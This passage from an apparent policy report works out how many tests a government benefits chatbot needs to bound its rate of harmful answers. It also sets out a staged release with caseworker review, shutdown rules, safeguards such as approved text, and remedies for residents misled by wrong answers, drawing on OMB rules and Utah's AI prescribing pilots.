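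| Wu and Hilton | Gradients or internal values | No |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | No |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Two versions of the model and all token probabilities | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Queries, in the slower version | Yes, for a rough forecast |
| Kim and colleagues | Queries and questions with computable answers | Yes, if it finds some failures to start from |
| Eshra and colleagues | Queries and a graded measure of severity | Not for wrong advice |
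| Sheahan and Carroll | Queries and public conversations | Only for general misbehavior |

The department would do best to combine the first two methods, using a large random sample to put an upper bound on the overall failure rate and smaller samples to measure the faults its red team finds. None of the more sophisticated methods has a track record with advice from a public agency.

### Which duties would produce enough evidence

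To show that a chatbot's overall failure rate is below one in 1,000, an agency needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, using questions drawn at random from those residents ask. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. None of the federal, state or city rules requires either number of tests, or red-teaming of the finished chatbot.

| Duty | Tests required | Evidence about rare harm |
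|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of high-impact AI (M-25-21) | Some, with no minimum | Enough only if the agency chooses a large, realistic sample |
| Federal impact assessment and independent review | None beyond the testing duty | None of its own |
| Federal vendor documents (M-26-04) | None | Scores for the model, not the finished chatbot |
| GSA's contract clause | None, but the government may run its own benchmarks | Enough if the agency uses this right on a large scale |
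| California's sandbox trials | Some, with no minimum | Weak while only public data is allowed |
| California's risk form | None | None of its own |
| Connecticut's assessment | No set number | Differences between groups, not errors that affect everyone |
| Texas's performance measures | No set number | Probably none, since the duty is unlikely to cover the chatbot |
| San José's review | None, since a department can describe a test without running it | Whatever the vendor reports |
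| New York's new office | Depends on its standards | Depends on its standards |

GSA's clause comes closest to supporting enough tests to find a rare harmful output, because it allows automated tests, and large-scale testing is hardly possible without them. However, the clause creates a right to test, not a duty. The federal testing duty is the next best, but only if an agency asks far more than the 20 questions that would be enough to comply.

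In the largest known test by an American agency, Maricopa County voluntarily tried 11,000 prompts on its chatbot before launch. If every prompt had been a randomly chosen real question and the county had recognized every harmful answer, it would have had a 67 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. If it had then found no failures, it could have concluded that the failure rate was below about one in 3,700.

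The hypothetical benefits department could afford stronger evidence. Marking 3,000 answers takes 150 hours and costs $9,000 at $60 an hour, well within the $60,000 the department spends each year on testing and review. Requiring 3,000 questions would be reasonable for any benefits chatbot of that size. Requiring 30,000 would be harder to justify unless the agency had a reliable automated grader.

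Requiring a test with no failures would also be too strict. A very good chatbot, with a failure rate of one in 100,000, would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 30,000-question tests. An agency that sees one failure needs about 47,000 questions in total to conclude that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the agency changes the chatbot to fix the fault, it has to start again with new questions.

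An agency with more or fewer users can decide how many harmful answers a year it is prepared to accept, and work out the size of the test from that:

clean tests needed = 3 × answers a year ÷ harmful answers accepted a year

The benefits department would need 30,000 tests with no harmful answers to support a limit of 100 harmful answers a year. A small town whose chatbot gives 5,000 answers a year would need only 3,000 such tests to support a limit of five.

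## Limited release, monitoring and shutdown

A benefits chatbot that gives no harmful answers in 3,000 tests could still harm about 1,000 people in its first year. More tests would reduce that uncertainty, but some faults appear only when residents start using the system. Before opening the chatbot to everyone, the department has to decide who will read the real conversations and which findings would be enough to switch it off.

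### What OMB requires after launch

In M-25-21, OMB lists several duties that last as long as an agency uses a high-impact system:

| Duty | What the agency must do | Qualification | Example for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically, to detect changes in the system, its data or its use | "Where feasible" | Caseworkers read a sample of real answers every week |
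| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | None | Staff learn to trace a wrong answer to its source |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and intervention suited to the use | None | A named supervisor can stop the chatbot |
| Fail-safe | Build in something that minimizes the risk of significant harm | "When practicable" and consistent with agency practice | If retrieval fails, the site shows the official page |
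| Appeals | Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review | "When appropriate" | A caseworker reviews a claim that came in late because of a wrong answer |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they write | "Where appropriate" | A button under each answer |

The training and appeal duties suit software that advises officials better than chatbots that answer the public directly. A trained caseworker may notice that an AI summary of a file looks wrong, but a claimant reads a chatbot's answer on her own, without that training.

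Agencies also need a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level". OMB doesn't define that level, so a department whose plan sets no numerical threshold can always argue that its chatbot is performing well enough.

In 2024, OMB's M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year and after every significant modification. Each review had to include new tests in a real-world context and involve someone outside the system's development and operation. OMB also encouraged agencies to finish testing with pilots and limited releases under strong monitoring, and told them to expand new features gradually where possible. M-25-21 has no yearly minimum and omits the advice on limited releases and gradual expansion. It also exempts certified pilots from the minimum practices, so an agency can now use a limited release to postpone testing.

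### When a changed chatbot needs new tests

A "significant modification" is an update to an AI application, or to the conditions in which people use it, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. OMB's examples are changes in functionality, underlying structure or performance. An agency's impact assessment must explain how the agency will reassess the system after such a change.

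Suppose the vendor replaces the benefits chatbot's model without telling anyone. The definition covers updates by anyone, and a new model is clearly a change in underlying structure. But the change counts only if it meaningfully alters the chatbot's impact, and the department can't know that until it has tested the new version. The sensible reading is that the department should run at least a short test whenever the model is replaced, and use the results to decide whether to run a full one. The monitoring duty supports this reading because monitoring must be able to detect changes to a system after deployment.

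The department will get little help from the rules on contracts. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* requires terms that let an agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, with data the vendor can't see. For updates, OMB only tells agencies to "consider" requiring notice of new features and components, and encourages them to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old one if the new one falls short. The memorandum it replaced required vendors to notify the agency and get its acceptance before adding new AI features or components, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*.

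GSA's clause also requires a seven-day notice, but only for changes that make a system worse in certain ways. A vendor that believes its update is an improvement may have nothing to report under that requirement. Cities and states can still borrow from the clause, as Zava advises private companies to do, although few cities and states have GSA's bargaining power.

A nightly test is the best protection against unannounced updates. The department already has 200 questions about deadlines, income limits and appeals. Software can ask all of them every night and compare the dates and amounts in the replies with the department's answer sheets. If an update makes one reply in 100 wrong, the first night's test has an 87 percent chance of detecting the problem. If it makes one reply in 1,000 wrong, the chance is only 18 percent, so the test will probably miss updates that cause only rare errors.

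### Utah's prescribing pilot

The best recent American example of a staged release is a one-year pilot in Utah, begun by Nolla Health on 5 October 2026, in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The system belongs to a private company with temporary relief from state licensing rules, not to a public agency, but the plan has nearly everything a benefits office would need.

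ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a three-stage release. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, physicians review a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

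If each patient gets one prescription and the physicians find no errors in the first 100, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, the limit is about 0.6 percent. (Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, spoke of the "next approximately 500" patients in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. That would make about 600 cases and a limit of 0.5 percent.)

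The company can advance with much weaker results than that. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the 95 percent target, even though the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10 percent. Many disagreements are harmless, since two good doctors may choose different creams. The target is tolerable for acne because it is paired with a ban on serious adverse events.

Suppose the AI later issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them each month is a serious mistake. A 10 percent sample has a one in ten chance of including that month's mistake. Over nine months, about the longest the third stage can last in a one-year pilot, the chance of catching at least one such mistake is 61 percent. The review of side effects improves those odds, because a patient whose face is burning will usually complain. A similar review would not catch an error that keeps someone from applying for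 food assistance, because that person has no symptom to report.

Fadul also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and called the pilot "a chance to do it live". Another 100 cases add almost nothing to the statistics, but they are useful because they test the system on real patients, who take badly lit photographs and leave things out of the questionnaire.

Utah's earlier pilot shows that a careful release can be slow. Doctronic, a company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, and doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). After about three months, a practitioner still had to authorize every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents up to that point. None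 of the clinician disagreements with the AI that the company reported had a risk rating above minor-to-moderate. Doctronic did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### A staged plan for the benefits chatbot

The benefits department could release its chatbot in four stages. The sizes are invented, and assume 2,700 answers a day at full use:

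| Stage | Who gets the answers | Number of answers | What caseworkers review | Failure rate if the review finds none | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 weeks) | People who send written questions | 1,000 | All, before sending | Below 1 in 333 | 63% |
| 2 (8 weeks) | 2 percent of visitors | 3,000 | All, by the next working day | Below 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 3 (12 weeks) | 10 percent of visitors | 22,700 | A random 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
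| 4 (each year) | Everyone | 1,000,000 | A random 3,000, plus all flagged answers | Below 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

If nothing changes during the first three stages and all 7,000 reviewed answers are harmless, the department can estimate that the failure rate is below about one in 2,300. The reviews would take 350 hours and cost $21,000 at $60 an hour. They would still have an even chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

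The plan also limits how many people a fault can reach. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, if caseworkers caught every bad draft in the first stage, about 26 people would get a harmful answer in the second and third stages. If the department had opened the chatbot to everyone for the same 24 weeks, about 450 people would get one. Reviewers would most likely find the fault in the second stage, so fewer than 26 people would get a harmful answer.

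A 24-week release that starts in January will end before the income limits for food assistance change in October. The department should again review every answer on that subject for a week or two when the new limits take effect.

In the fourth stage, the flagged answers matter more than the random sample. Suppose an automated grader reads all 1,000,000 answers from a year, catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the grader would find 90 of the 100 harmful answers, while a random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. Caseworkers would spend about 500 hours, or $30,000, reviewing the false alarms. Automated graders are often too lenient with advice, but even one that caught half of the harmful answers would find far more than the sample. Because users would already have read the answers by then, the chatbot should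 invite them to leave an email address for corrections.

#### When to stop, and who decides

The department should write down its reasons for stopping before the first resident uses the chatbot:

| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| A leak of someone else's personal data | Switch the whole chatbot off immediately |
| Advice that would make a person lose weeks of benefits | Switch off that subject the same day, and the whole chatbot if nobody has found the cause by the next day |
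| More than four recoverable harmful answers in 3,000 | Go back one stage |
| A wrong date or amount in the nightly test | Show only official text on that subject until staff know why |
| Nobody answering the telephone line the chatbot refers people to | Stop admitting new users |

Once a chatbot is fully deployed, it is important to be able to switch off a single subject. At about a million answers a year, a very good chatbot that gave advice with irreversible consequences once in 100,000 answers would do so about ten times a year. Closing the entire service each time would needlessly send many people back to the telephone queue.

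Pausing the chatbot should be easier than restarting it. Any caseworker on review duty and any call center supervisor should be able to stop it at any hour without asking permission. Only the deputy director should be able to restart it, and only after someone outside the project has seen the new test results. OMB requires human intervention but does not specify who must have the authority to stop the system. If a department has not named anyone, a caseworker who finds a dangerous answer on a Friday evening may spend the weekend looking for someone who can stop the chatbot.

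Staff should practice a shutdown before launch and check that the button works, that the site deletes stored answers, and that visitors see the ordinary pages and a telephone number in place of the chatbot.

### Safeguards that work without finding every fault

Some protections reduce harm from faults that nobody has discovered. Four are common in public chatbots, and the evidence for them is uneven.

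An agency can restrict a chatbot to approved text in two ways. The weaker way is to have the model write its own replies from official pages, as Alaska's probate assistant did when it invented a law school in testing. The stronger way is to have it display sentences that staff have already approved, so it can pick the wrong passage but can't make up a deadline. California's 2025 risk form suggests a set of validated responses to common questions. If such responses covered 60 percent of the benefits chatbot's traffic, harmful answers would probably fall by less than 60 percent, because rare faults tend to involve unusual questions.

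A link to the source lets a careful reader discover a mistake. In 2025, reporters could see that Ask CAL FIRE's containment figure was six days old because the chatbot gave its date. GSA proposed in its March 2026 draft clause that systems provide direct links and the relevant excerpts. The excerpt is probably more useful than the link because users can read it without clicking. If one user in ten opens a link and half of those notice the error, the link prevents only 5 percent of the harm, or none if it leads to an outdated page.

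**Refusing high-stakes subjects.** Doctronic's system doesn't handle painkillers, injectables or ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). An outside red team found possible weaknesses under hostile use, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to typical users. A benefits office will find it harder to exclude subjects, because software can check a drug's name against a list but has to interpret a rambling question to recognize that it concerns an appeal. That can be unreliable. In September 2026, America.gov refused some users but not others who asked the same thing. Refusals also withhold help on the subjects where people often need it most.

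**Handing the conversation to staff.** Nolla's patients can message a physician at any time at no extra charge, and patients who don't improve move to a clinician. Neither Utah pilot has yet published figures on how much harm this prevents. Staffing limits how many conversations the benefits chatbot can hand over. If it handed over 5 percent, and each answer were a separate conversation, staff would take 50,000 calls a year. At $8 each, the calls would cost $400,000, half of what the department hoped to save. The spending may still be worthwhile, since some of those people would have called anyway.

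The department should start with approved text for deadlines, income limits and appeals. It is the only one of the four measures that prevents an invented deadline without relying on the claimant to notice something or a busy employee to answer the phone.

### Whether the public should find the faults

Mayor Adams defended New York's MyCity chatbot by arguing that technology improves when users find its problems. The best argument for this view is that testers can't predict everything residents will ask, and a test copy never quite matches the live system. This mismatch caused most of the error in OpenAI's worst forecast.

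Delaying deployment also harms people who miss deadlines because they can't get through to a benefits office. Utah officials make a similar case for AI that prescribes medication. In an interview with KSL, Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI policy office, cited long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers.

Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Under the four-stage plan, residents would get about 427,000 fewer answers in the first 24 weeks than under an immediate full launch. If one answer in 500 would have saved somebody from losing benefits, about 850 people would lose benefits because of the delay. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the delay would protect about 430 people from a harmful answer, so launching at once would be better. Waiting would be much better if the failure rate were one in 100, because the delay would then protect about 4,300 people. The department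 doesn't know the failure rate until somebody checks the answers.

Opponents of testing in public object first to the lack of consent. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich's complaint that the city was releasing "unproven" software "without oversight". Nolla's patients are adults who give informed consent and can see a dermatologist instead. A laid-off worker has only one benefits office to go to, may not realize that she is taking part in a test, and bears the loss if it goes badly.

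Their other objection, which is more practical and harder to answer, is that people rarely report a wrong answer that sounds right, as with MyCity. A city can therefore leave a chatbot open for months and learn very little.

Public use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss, but only if somebody competent reads the answers. The amount of evidence depends on how many answers staff review, not on how many weeks pass, so faster review can shorten the delay. If the second stage included 10 percent of visitors instead of 2 percent, it would produce 3,000 answers in 11 days instead of eight weeks. Two caseworkers could review them as they came in, for the same $9,000. The department would still need some weeks to see consequences such as late claims. A department that says it can't accept a long delay should therefore hire more reviewers before it considers skipping the review.

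### What someone can do after relying on a wrong answer

A person who loses money because of a federal chatbot's advice will usually struggle to recover any of it. *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* rules out payments that a statute doesn't allow, however misleading the official advice was. Suing for negligence is also difficult because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government over many careless acts by its employees, excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to a couple who had overpaid for a house because of a careless federal appraisal.

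Companies have less protection. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. San José, by contrast, suggests a warning that tells residents not to treat AI text as an official source. Utah's rule doesn't guarantee that a patient would win in court. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet worked out whether Doctronic is responsible for its AI's mistakes.

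The appeals requirement in M-25-21 helps only people affected by an AI-enabled decision. An applicant who is denied for filing late on a chatbot's advice can ask a caseworker to review the denial, but if the chatbot persuaded the person not to apply, there is no decision to review.

Some benefit programs have their own remedies for wrong advice, and these are often the best option. Under the Social Security Act, if misinformation from an officer or employee of the Social Security Administration caused someone not to apply for monthly benefits, the agency can treat the person as having applied on the day of the misinformation or the day they became eligible, whichever was later. Congress wrote this rule in 1989 without considering chatbots, and the agency could argue that a chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee. Accepting that argument would be harsh on a claimant who used the chatbot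 because the agency had put it where its telephone number used to be. Many states can also backdate an unemployment claim for good cause. State courts differ on whether a government must ever honor its own wrong advice.

Claimants need proof for all of these routes. The chatbot may give the correct answer by the time a claimant complains, so the department should let every user download a dated transcript with a reference number. The department should also keep its own copy, along with a record of the chatbot's version and the pages the chatbot retrieved, at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. Those records will contain sensitive details and need strong protection. Where the law allows, the department could announce in advance that it will treat anyone with a transcript of wrong filing advice as having filed on the transcript's date.
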